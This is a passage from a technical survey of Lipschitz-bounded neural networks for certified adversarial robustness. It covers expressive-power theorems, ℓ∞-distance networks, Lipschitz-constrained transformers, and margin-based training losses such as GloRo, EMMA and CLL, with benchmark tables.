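|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% |
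| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

The first two rows differ by 0.2 percentage points even though the activations are equivalent, so differences of this size are weak evidence of a difference in expressive power. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop at β = 1 to the loss of channels that pass through unchanged.

Pooling layers can also shrink a change more than the Lipschitz bound requires. If every one of a channel's 64 positions changes by 1, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8, but the average changes by only 1. LipNeXt instead takes the ℓ2 norm over the positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz but can preserve the full length of 8.

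Anil and colleagues also gave a reason to prefer orthogonal layers. If a network with one output and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, one can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore does not reduce the network's ability to represent signed distance classifiers, whose certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

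### Which functions a bounded network can approximate

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a bounded, closed set. Their proof adapts a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The family of functions that the networks compute must meet two conditions:

- For any two functions in the family, their maximum and minimum are also in it.
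- For any two inputs x and y and any two target values that differ by at most the distance between x and y, some function in the family takes those values there.

To approximate a target f to within ε, we fix x and choose, for each y, a function in the family that equals f at both x and y. Each of these functions stays above f − ε near its own y, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the set. The maximum of the corresponding functions is therefore above f − ε everywhere and equals f at x. Taking the minimum of these maxima over enough different x gives a function within ε of f everywhere. Maxima and minima of 1-Lipschitz functions are 1-Lipschitz, so every function in this construction is too.

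GroupSort can compute the maximum of two networks' outputs, but both networks must first receive the input. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest coordinate change, which is the same for (x, x) as for x, so a 1-Lipschitz layer can copy the input without shrinking it. Under the ℓ2 norm, (x, x) moves √2 times as far as x, so the layer has to shrink both copies. The theorem therefore uses ℓ∞ constraints on the weights.

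A network with ℓ∞ constraints on its later layers can still give ℓ2 guarantees for a single output if each row of its first matrix has an ℓ2 length of at most 1. A perturbation δ then changes each first-layer unit by at most ‖δ‖₂, and the later layers can't increase the largest change. But most networks built for ℓ2 certification limit the spectral norm of every layer, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

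*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) describes a simple function that those networks can't represent with MaxMin. The function rises with slope 1 up to x = −1/2, falls with slope −1 until x = 1/2, and then rises again with slope 1, like the letter N. Its outputs at −x and x differ by 2x − 2, so for large x they are almost as far apart as the inputs.

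A network of absolute values can't produce this shape. Suppose an absolute-value unit in the first layer receives ax + b with a ≠ 0. Far from zero it gives almost the same output for x and −x, so the layer loses a fixed share of the distance between them, and later layers can't restore it. Avoiding the loss requires a = 0, but then the unit's output is constant and adds no nonlinearity. Repeating the argument for each layer shows that the whole network must be linear to avoid the loss. MaxMin can't produce the shape either, because it is an absolute value after a rotation. Prach and Lampert extended the result to every activation with two linear pieces, including ReLU and leaky ReLU.

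This proof concerns exact representation on the entire number line. Prach and Lampert also trained three-layer networks to fit the function between −3 and 3, and concluded that MaxMin networks seem unable to approximate it well there either.

Prach and Lampert use the N-shape as the activation, with two learned values that determine where the slope changes. Networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz, piecewise linear function of one variable. A function with k corners takes k + 5 linear layers of width 2. Earlier work had shown that general activations with three linear pieces could do the same, but these were difficult to train, and one method needed three learning rates and extra loss terms. Prach and Lampert describe the N-activation as competitive with MaxMin in image classification, but warn that greater expressive power does not necessarily bring higher certified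 robust accuracy.

### How a skip connection helps ReLU

The convex potential layer from the previous section uses ReLU, yet it computes −|x| with a single unit. With two inputs, it can also reproduce MaxMin exactly. Set W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0. The layer then maps (a, b′) to

(a + ReLU(b′ − a), b′ − ReLU(b′ − a)) = (max(a, b′), min(a, b′)).

The skip connection carries the values that ReLU would otherwise delete, and ReLU only has to compute the correction.

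*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this construction to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed set. The first theorem allows any width and depth, and does not limit the first linear map as long as the complete network is 1-Lipschitz. This lets the network copy its input, but the first map's norm can inflate the product bound, which makes certification difficult.

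Murari and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for networks in which every layer obeys a norm constraint. These networks have constrained linear maps between their residual layers, and their hidden width stays fixed as the depth grows. Standard optimisers can train them, but the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Depth is less well understood for 1-Lipschitz networks than for ordinary networks, which can approximate any continuous function with two layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) noted that nobody had proved a similar fixed-depth result for 1-Lipschitz networks.

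### Networks with several outputs

A classifier needs one score per class, but the theory of what a bounded network can represent is incomplete for networks with several outputs. Brau and colleagues consider the general case unknown. Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to several outputs, but that result leaves the first map unconstrained. Their theorem for networks with every layer constrained covers only one output.

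If a separate 1-Lipschitz network computes each of ten scores, the full list of scores may still move up to √10 times as far as the input. The appendix on GroupSort in *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) gives this square-root factor for the same construction.

For certification, though, separate scores can be enough. Let each score be the signed distance to its class's region, positive inside and negative outside. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the difference between two scores changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the nearest rival region is at distance r from an input, the predicted class scores r and that rival scores −r. The margin is 2r, and dividing it by 2 gives the exact radius r. Theorems for scalar functions therefore imply that bounded networks can certify nearly the full radius of any fixed multi-class classifier, although each class may need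 its own large network. It remains unproved that a shared network with a 1-Lipschitz list of scores can approximate every 1-Lipschitz map.

### Designs for the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 guarantee helps little against ℓ∞ perturbations of the usual size. On CIFAR-10, researchers often allow every value to change by up to 8/255, which can move the image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, about twelve times the usual ℓ2 radius.

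Orthogonal layers don't help either, because they can increase the ℓ∞ norm. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45° gives (√2, 0), which raises the norm from 1 to √2. A square matrix that preserves all ℓ∞ distances can only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if the absolute values in each row of its matrix add up to at most 1.

In 2022, Bohang Zhang and co-authors used Boolean functions to show how restrictive this constraint can be. The OR function is a simple example. The origin in d dimensions has one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have the other. Each of these d points is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the origin, so the best possible radius is 1/2, which the score max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2 achieves.

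A network with constrained rows and activations that act on each unit separately can't come close when d is large:

1. Moving from the origin to the i-th point changes a first-layer unit by its i-th weight. Over all d points, the sizes of these changes add up to at most 1.
2. A 1-Lipschitz activation can't increase any of the changes.
3. A unit in the next layer combines earlier units with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so its own d changes also total at most 1.
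4. By repetition, the same limit holds for the final score. The score therefore changes by at most 1/d between the origin and at least one of the points.

If the network classifies both inputs correctly, its scores for them have opposite signs, so at least one score is within 1/(2d) of zero and the certified radius at that input is at most 1/(2d). This is 1/4 instead of 1/2 in two dimensions, and about 0.0006 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. Adding layers doesn't change this limit. GroupSort avoids it because sorting compares units with each other and so can compute the maximum directly.

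ℓ∞-distance networks, which Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2021, take this idea further. They replace each weighted sum with

‖x − w‖_∞ + b,

the largest difference between the input and a stored list w. By the triangle inequality, the unit is 1-Lipschitz for any w, so the weights need no constraint. With w = 0 and b = −1/2, a single unit solves the OR problem. Training is harder because only the coordinate with the largest difference receives a gradient. Zhang and co-authors therefore began with an ℓp norm and gradually raised p.

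On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the first networks reached a certified robust accuracy of 33.3%. A better loss raised it to 40.1% in 2022, which suggests that much of the initial weakness came from training. The Boolean-function paper generalised these networks to SortNet, which uses sorted values and reached 40.4%. In 2024, Altstidl and co-authors used generated training images to help improve on the best previous deterministic result by 1.4 percentage points.

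### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in its input, such as words or image patches. Each position has a list of numbers called a token. Attention compares each token with every other, converts the comparison scores into weights with a softmax and returns the weighted average of the tokens. In standard attention, learned matrices first transform the tokens, and the scores are dot products of the transformed tokens.

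For a simple example, take three tokens with one number each, 0, R and −R, and leave out the matrices. The first token's scores are all zero, so the three tokens get equal weights and the output is 0. Now change the first token from 0 to a tiny number t. Its scores for the other two tokens become tR and −tR, which shifts weight towards R. The output becomes approximately

t · (1/3 + 2R²/3).

Attention magnifies the change by a factor of 67 when R = 10 and 6,667 when R = 100. R has no upper limit, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

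Attention has a Lipschitz bound if the tokens have bounded size, but that bound can grow with the square of the maximum token size. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's values to a standard spread, also amplifies perturbations, and this amplification grows without limit as those values become equal.

In 2021, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih replaced the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the scores for R and −R become about −R², so their weights shrink much faster than their values grow. This works when both tokens in a comparison go through the same learned matrix, because each token is then at distance zero from itself and distant tokens can't dominate the average. However, Brau and colleagues note that the Lipschitz bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

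LipsFormer, which Qi and co-authors introduced in 2023, replaces every part of the transformer that has no Lipschitz bound. It uses scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product, subtracts each token's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, and gives the residual branches smaller weights. But it doesn't constrain the weight matrices during training, so its overall bound can still become very large.

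### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) constrained the weight matrices after every training step. They removed layer normalisation and divided the GELU activation by its maximum slope. In a network with N layers, they made each residual connection a weighted average, with weight (N − 1)/N on the input and 1/N on the block's output. They also divided the attention scores by the token dimension d instead of √d, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 if no token has a root-mean-square value above 1.

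The calculation first limits how large the tokens can become at each layer, then uses these limits to bound attention. Training with the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, gave lower bounds than training with the more common AdamW at the same performance.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly.

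| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |

The model that matched the baseline also used four times as much training text. A smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2, so the conflict is less severe on an easier task.

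A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful certified radius, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. The bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, but small activations on ordinary text don't limit what an adversary can do.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square, and a single score in a list of n can change by up to √n times the root mean square change. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that factor is more than 220. The bound also applies to small changes in the numbers that represent a token, whereas someone attacking a text model replaces whole words or characters.

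Newhouse and colleagues report no certified radii for their transformers, but they tested robustness on simpler CIFAR-10 networks without attention. Two of these networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. For the transformers, the clearest benefit of constraining the weights was stable training without layer normalisation. The same architecture diverged when the constraints were removed.

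In 2025, Abad Rocamora and co-authors instead bounded each layer of a text model with respect to edit distance. Brau and colleagues explain that one pass through such a model certifies robustness to a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, which are closer to what an attacker would change.

In their October 2026 survey, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz-bounded image model, uses design ideas from transformers but has shifts instead of attention.

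## Choosing a loss that enlarges certified radii

Once a network has a known Lipschitz bound L, its certified robust accuracy depends only on its margins. Let M(x, y) be the score of the correct class y minus the highest other score, which is negative when the network misclassifies x. Since the certified radius is M / (√2 · L), Brau and colleagues write

CRA(ε) = the probability that M(x, y) > √2 · L · ε.

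For L = 1 and the usual radius of 36/255, the required margin is 0.20. The Lipschitz bound limits how fast a margin can shrink but doesn't make the margin large, so a bounded network trained without regard to its margins gives valid certificates with radii close to zero. For example, Chiron and colleagues used ordinary cross-entropy to train a CIFAR-10 network with L = 128. It classified 88.6% of test images correctly, but its CRA was 0.8%.

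Gradient descent can't maximise CRA directly, because each image either counts towards it or doesn't, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that unchanged. Training therefore needs a loss that varies gradually with the margin. The losses in this section are all computed from the scores, while others use distances between representations. The faster an image's loss falls as its margin grows, the more strongly the loss pushes on that image. The losses in this section differ mainly in how strongly they push on three kinds of image: those that already have the required radius, those that nearly have it, and those that the network gets wrong.

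### Hinge loss, offset and temperature

The hinge loss follows directly from the formula for CRA:

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

The gradient of a hinge loss with respect to the margin is zero for every image with a certified radius of at least ε, so those images stop influencing training. For every other image, the gradient has magnitude 1, whether the image falls just short of the required margin or is badly misclassified.

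Ordinary cross-entropy has no such threshold. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), which keeps falling as M grows and never reaches zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training first adds √2 · L · ε to the score of every wrong class. For two classes the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(√2·L·ε − M)).

An image with a certified radius of exactly ε now has the same loss that an image on the decision boundary has under ordinary cross-entropy. Because the formula includes the network's Lipschitz bound L, training can reduce the loss by widening the margins or by lowering L.

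Prach and Lampert added a temperature in 2022. Their loss subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t before the softmax. For two classes it is

t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

The outer factor t keeps the push from exceeding 1 and doesn't affect which network has the lowest loss. Brau and colleagues give √2 · L · ε as a typical offset. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss max(0, m − M). As t grows, it approaches a straight line with a push of 1/2 on every image, so training maximises the average margin regardless of how many images have the required radius.

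The table shows the push from each loss in a two-class network with L = 1 and ε = 36/255.

| Loss | Misclassified, M = −0.30 | Nearly certified, M = 0.15 | Certified with room to spare, M = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| With offset 0.20 (Lipschitz-margin training) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| With temperature 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| With offset 0.20 and temperature 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
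| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The offset alone hardly changes how much weight each image gets in training, because margins of this size are small compared with a temperature of 1. A low temperature alone concentrates training on misclassified images but gives almost no weight to the nearly certified image. Together, the two settings approximate the hinge loss, with a gradual transition instead of a sharp corner.

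### How temperature trades accuracy against radius

Suppose two training images of different classes lie 0.6 apart, and the network outputs two scores and has L = 1. The difference between the scores can change by at most √2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.85 from one image to the other. The two margins therefore add up to at most 0.85, and if they are equal, each is at most about 0.42. Margins of this size give both images a certified radius of 0.3, which is half the distance between them, and no classifier can give both a larger radius.

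Ordinary cross-entropy is still 0.50 at this solution, compared with 0.69 on the decision boundary. Its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.40, compared with 0.50 on the boundary, so the loss still favors widening margins that can't grow. At a temperature of 0.05, the cross-entropy (before the outer factor t) and the gradient magnitude are both about 0.0002, so only images near the boundary still have much effect on training.

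The wasted push does harm when lowering the loss on some images raises it on others. Suppose ten almost identical images belong to class A, and a single image of class B lies 0.6 away from them. With ordinary cross-entropy, the total loss is lowest when A leads by 2.41 at its own ten images and by 1.56 at the B image, so the network misclassifies the B image. Shifting the boundary would correct this, but the small increases in loss on the ten A images would add up to more than the decrease on the B image.

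At a temperature of 0.05, the best solution has A leading by 0.48 at its images and B leading by 0.37 at its image. The network now classifies all eleven correctly. The radius of the A images falls from 1.70 to 0.34, and the B image has a radius of 0.26. The lower temperature raises both clean accuracy and CRA at 36/255, but it lowers CRA at a radius of 1. Brau and colleagues likewise observed that higher temperatures help at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

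The Lipschitz bound is 1 in both cases, and only the loss differs. This illustrates the claim by Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, that the loss, more than the constraint, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the decision boundary, so a network with L = 1 can in principle produce any boundary that a network with a finite bound can. A particular architecture may still be unable to represent the rescaled function. For example, ReLU layers that are each held to a bound of 1 can't represent the absolute value.

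By the same rescaling, training with bound L and ordinary cross-entropy is equivalent to training with bound 1 and temperature 1/L. Chiron and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of L, so their results also show the effect of temperature. The last column gives the two-class cross-entropy of an image whose certified radius is exactly 36/255. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, used here with a radius of 0.5, which is larger than the radius for CRA.

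| L | Equivalent temperature at L = 1 | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5 | Loss at a radius of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves all three kinds of accuracy, as lowering the temperature did for the eleven images. Above L = 4, clean accuracy keeps rising but CRA falls. At L = 128, the loss is nearly zero long before an image reaches the required radius, so training stops increasing the margin. An offset addresses this by shifting the margin at which the loss approaches zero.

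The L = 128 network still resisted AutoAttack on 32.8% of images at a radius more than three times the one used for CRA. Its very low CRA is therefore due partly to fragility and partly to robustness that the Lipschitz bound can't prove, because the network's scores rise much more slowly than the bound allows.

### Losses for networks without a fixed bound

Some networks have no built-in limit on L. Training has to keep the bound small through the loss, and Leino and colleagues' GloRo loss does so by adding an extra class that means "cannot certify". If j is the predicted class and L_ji bounds how fast its lead over class i can change, the score of the extra class is

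F_⊥(x) = the maximum over i ≠ j of (F_i(x) + ε · L_ji).

This score exceeds the predicted class's score exactly when the bound allows another class to outscore the predicted one within a distance of ε. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the extended list of scores, with the original label as the correct class. The coding errors that Tobler and colleagues found concern GloRo's certification program, not this loss.

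For a correctly classified image, the extra class acts much like the offset in Lipschitz-margin training. Misclassified images behave differently. With two classes, the rival of the wrongly predicted class j is the correct class y, so the extra score is F_y + ε · L_jy. The loss is then

log(1 + e^(F_j − F_y) + e^(ε·L_jy)).

The last term doesn't depend on the margin, so training can reduce it only by lowering the Lipschitz bound. Training on images that the network can't classify correctly therefore pushes the network to be smoother everywhere.

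Hu, Zou and colleagues found another weakness when there are many classes. The extra class depends only on the most threatening competing class, and lowering that class's score may make another class the most threatening. During the first 100 epochs, the most threatening class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

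Their loss, efficient margin maximisation (EMMA), gives every wrong class its own handicap:

−log( e^(F_y) / Σ_i e^(F_i + ε_i·L_yi) ).

Here ε_i is the radius that the image currently has against class i, cut off below at 0 and above at ε. For the correct class, ε_y is 0. The effect on an image differs from rival to rival:

- If class i scores higher than the correct class, ε_i is 0 and the loss treats that rival as ordinary cross-entropy would. The network first has to learn the right answer.
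- If the correct class leads by too little for a radius of ε, the handicap brings class i exactly level with it. With two classes, the push is 1/2, however small the lead is.
- If the image already has a radius of at least ε against class i, the handicap stays at ε · L_yi and the push fades as the lead grows.

Backpropagation has to treat ε_i as a constant. Otherwise any increase in the lead would increase the handicap by the same amount, and the gradient that widens the lead would vanish. Certification after training still uses the full radius ε for every rival.

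Fazlyab and colleagues instead add a term that depends on a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. That bound is the smallest of the pairwise radii R_i = (F_y − F_i) / L_yi. A minimum passes its gradient to only one rival, so they replace it with the soft minimum

R_soft = −(1/s) · log Σ_i e^(−s·R_i),

where s sets how closely R_soft follows the minimum. With C classes, it is below the true minimum by at most log(C − 1)/s, so it never overstates the certified radius. If two rivals have radii of 0.20 and 0.25 and s = 20, the nearer one gets 73% of the push and the other 27%.

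The complete loss is cross-entropy plus λ · g(R_soft), where g is a decreasing function and λ sets the term's weight. This term applies only to correctly classified images, so unlike in GloRo, misclassified images don't directly push the network toward a lower Lipschitz bound.

On CIFAR-10, the method's CRA was 5.8 percentage points higher than GloRo's on a network of about the same size. Accuracy under attack was 3.1 points higher, which suggests that some of the gain came from greater robustness and some from tighter certification. Clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Fazlyab and colleagues also used the tighter LipLT bound. On Tiny-ImageNet, their CRA was 4.4 points below GloRo's, although they describe their results as on par with the state of the art.

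### Where to spend a limited margin

Singla and co-authors argued that cross-entropy doesn't enlarge margins enough in Lipschitz-bounded networks. They subtracted a reward for the margin, known as certificate regularisation:

cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M).

The reward adds a constant push of γ to every correctly classified image and nothing to misclassified ones. Lai and colleagues criticise the sudden change this causes in the gradient at M = 0, and note that the reward can dominate the gradient. For example, with γ = 0.3 and a margin of 3, two-class cross-entropy gives a push of 0.05 and the reward gives one six times as large. This image already has a radius of 2.1 in a 1-Lipschitz network, yet the reward pushes on it as hard as on an image that is barely classified correctly.

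Lai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to stop enlarging the margins of such images. They measure a network family's capacity by its empirical Rademacher complexity. Each training image gets a random label of 1 or −1, and the complexity is how well the family's best-matching function fits those labels, averaged over many random labellings. They prove that low capacity raises the lowest achievable value of a loss that penalises small margins. A Lipschitz-bounded network therefore can't give every image a large margin, and enlarging the margin of an easy image may leave less for a difficult one.

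The logit annealing loss used to train BRONet puts less weight on images whose margins are already large. Brau and colleagues explain that this lets training use the network's limited capacity to enlarge the margins of the remaining images. The hinge loss also discounts easy images, but its gradient drops abruptly to zero at a single margin.

### Calibrating the loss to the bound

When L can change during training, a temperature chosen at the start soon stops having its intended effect. A temperature of 0.05 is low for margins around 0.4, but the network could multiply all its scores by 100, which would raise those margins to around 40. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with the calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL), which measures everything in input distance.

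For two classes they use a single score f, positive for one class and negative for the other. If K is its Lipschitz bound, the certified radius of a correctly classified image is r = |f| / K. Let r be negative for a misclassified image. The loss is then

log(1 + e^((ε − r)/σ)) + λK²,

with

σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

The radius ε is the offset and σ is the temperature, both in units of input distance. The user chooses p, a number below 0.5 that Losch and colleagues call slack. A larger p gives a higher temperature and makes the loss more tolerant of images inside the margin. With ε = 0.15, p = 0.001 gives σ = 0.022 and p = 0.25 gives σ = 0.137.

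Dividing by K means that scaling up the network's scores no longer lowers the first term. The small penalty λK² only keeps K from growing without limit. On CIFAR-10, values of λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ worked about equally well. With more than two classes, the loss compares the correct class with each other class, using the Lipschitz bound for that pair. In the published multi-class formula, the offset is 2ε instead of ε, so training still pushes strongly to enlarge the radius of an image whose radius is exactly ε.

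Losch and colleagues illustrate the effect with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, separated by a gap of 0.3, so a perfect classifier can give every point a radius of 0.15. Training with GloRo produced too smooth a boundary and left some points without that radius. CLL certified every point at that radius with a slack of 10⁻¹², but with a slack of 0.25 it produced nearly the same boundary as GloRo.

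Losch and colleagues conclude that too low a Lipschitz constant makes the decision function too smooth, which harms both clean accuracy and CRA. This is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' emphasis on the loss, because the constant in Losch and colleagues' claim includes the scaling inside the loss. It equals 1/σ for CLL and is proportional to 1/t for a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary temperature. Too low a constant and too high a temperature are therefore the same problem.

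Losch and colleagues' measurements support this reading. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained with CLL had score bounds of 709 and 72, but the constant that includes the loss was 11.6 for both, and their CRA was 61.3% and 61.4%. In another experiment, 1-Lipschitz networks with 3, 7 and 25 layers never certified more than 90% of the points in the two crescents. They varied the depth and the weight of certificate regularisation, but not the temperature, so the result doesn't show that L = 1 was the obstacle.

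The two accounts differ more in their explanation. Losch and colleagues rely on theorems in which a small Lipschitz constant limits a network's complexity and so its ability to fit the data. But a small constant prevents a network from fitting the data only if the loss also requires large scores, because rescaling the scores changes the constant without changing any prediction.

In a network with a fixed bound, a practitioner can adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness by changing the temperature. A network trained with GloRo, however, can cancel any change in temperature by rescaling its scores. Losch and colleagues confirmed this by varying GloRo's temperature, which had no effect on the constant that includes the loss and little or none on accuracy. For such networks, the loss has to take the current bound into account, as CLL does.

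Slack and training radius work best when adjusted together. On Tiny-ImageNet, a training radius of 0.5 with a slack of 0.05 gave 37.1% clean accuracy and 25.7% certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 36/255. Raising the training radius to 0.75 and lowering the slack to 0.005 gave 37.5% and 26.0%. The second setting targets larger radii but has a lower temperature σ, 0.14 instead of 0.17.

### Letting calibration set the bound

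Chiron and colleagues' Lipschitz scaling training (LiST) removes the need to choose the temperature by hand. It aims for a network whose reported confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The standard way to calibrate a finished network is to divide its scores by a number T chosen on separate data, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. LiST uses T during training instead:

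1. Train for one epoch with the current bound L, using 90% of the training images.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the other 10%.
3. Replace L with L/T. This tightens the bound if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident.
4. Repeat until L has settled, then fix it and train for another 100 epochs on all the images.

On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final values within 3% of each other, although Chiron and colleagues haven't proved that there is only one possible end point. The final value depends on the data and fell to 5.2 with only 1,000 training images.

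Rescaling a finished network does not achieve the same result as this procedure. Multiplying the scores of a network trained with L = 1 by only about 1.85 calibrated it, whereas a network trained with a bound of about 32 was calibrated without rescaling and had learned a different, more accurate function.

The calibrated bound isn't a good choice for someone who wants certificates, although it is well defined and Chiron and colleagues describe it as a principled equilibrium between accuracy and robustness. LiST reached a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a CRA of 34.5%, compared with a CRA of 62.1% for the network with L fixed at 4. LiST's CRA is also uncertain, since Chiron and colleagues report 25.8% elsewhere for what appear to be the same settings.

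Adding an offset of 3 gave a clean accuracy of 76.9% and a CRA of 63.1%, close to the 78.2% and 62.1% at L = 4. The main benefit of LiST is better calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.2 percentage points with LiST and 13.5 with L = 4.

### Experiments that change only the loss

Losch and colleagues replaced the loss in several existing training setups with CLL and chose its settings so that clean accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Each cell in the table shows the result with the original loss, then with CLL.

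| Dataset, network and original loss | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer network without a fixed bound, GloRo | 77.4% → 77.6% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SOC layers, certificate regularisation | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CPL layers, CPL's original margin loss | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |
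| CIFAR-10, SLL layers, offset and temperature | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CPL layers, CPL's original margin loss | 47.8% → 47.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | 12.6% → 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL layers, offset and temperature | 46.5% → 46.9% | 36.5% → 36.6% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ten-layer network without a fixed bound, GloRo variant | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 9.0% → 10.7% |

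CLL made almost no difference to the SLL networks. Their original loss already had an offset and a temperature, and CLL with a fixed bound has essentially the same form. This is good evidence that the gains in the other rows come from setting the scale of the loss correctly, not from another feature of CLL.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. For networks with fixed bounds, Losch and colleagues also removed the constraint on the last layer and found that this helped slightly. Part of the improvement probably also comes from tighter bounds. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the steepest slope they could find rose from 71% of the computed bound to 80%. A change of that size would enlarge the certified radii by about 13% even if the decision boundary stayed where it was.

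Hu, Zou and colleagues kept each architecture fixed and compared EMMA with a GloRo variant that adds a term to balance clean accuracy against robustness. The table gives CRA at 36/255 with the GloRo variant, then with EMMA.

| Dataset | Classes | Plain convolutional network | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 58.8% → 59.2% | 66.2% → 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 34.0% → 35.0% | 37.3% → 37.8% |
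| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 26.6% → 27.4% | 28.8% → 30.3% |

For LiResNet, the gain from EMMA grows with the number of classes, as expected if EMMA helps by handling all rival classes at once. The pattern is weaker for the plain network, where the gain was slightly larger on CIFAR-100 than on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, switching from the plain network to LiResNet raised CRA by about seven percentage points, far more than switching the loss did for either network.

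## Training for greater separation between classes in the representation

Some training methods act on the encoder's representation instead of on the scores. They pull representations of the same class together and push different classes apart, so that a perturbation has to move an image's representation further to reach another class. An adversary changes the input, not the representation directly, and the encoder's Lipschitz constant limits how far the representation can move in response.

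### The separation limit

Let x and x′ be images of two different classes at a distance D in the input space. If the encoder φ has Lipschitz constant L, the distance S between their representations satisfies

S = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · D.

If the head classifies both images correctly, its boundary crosses the line between the two representations, so at least one of them lies within S/2 of the boundary. Dividing by L, as the encoder-and-head theorem does, gives a limit on the smaller of the two certified radii:

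S / (2L) ≤ D / 2.

The table applies this to two images that lie 2 apart.

| Encoder's Lipschitz constant L | Separation S | Separation per unit of L | Largest radius that both images can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Stretching the classes from 2 to 20 apart requires L to be at least 10, and the radius stays at 1. The encoder in the last row separates the classes two and a half times as far as the one in the first row, but allows a radius only a quarter as large. Separation, like a margin, matters only relative to L, and the ratio S/L can never exceed D.

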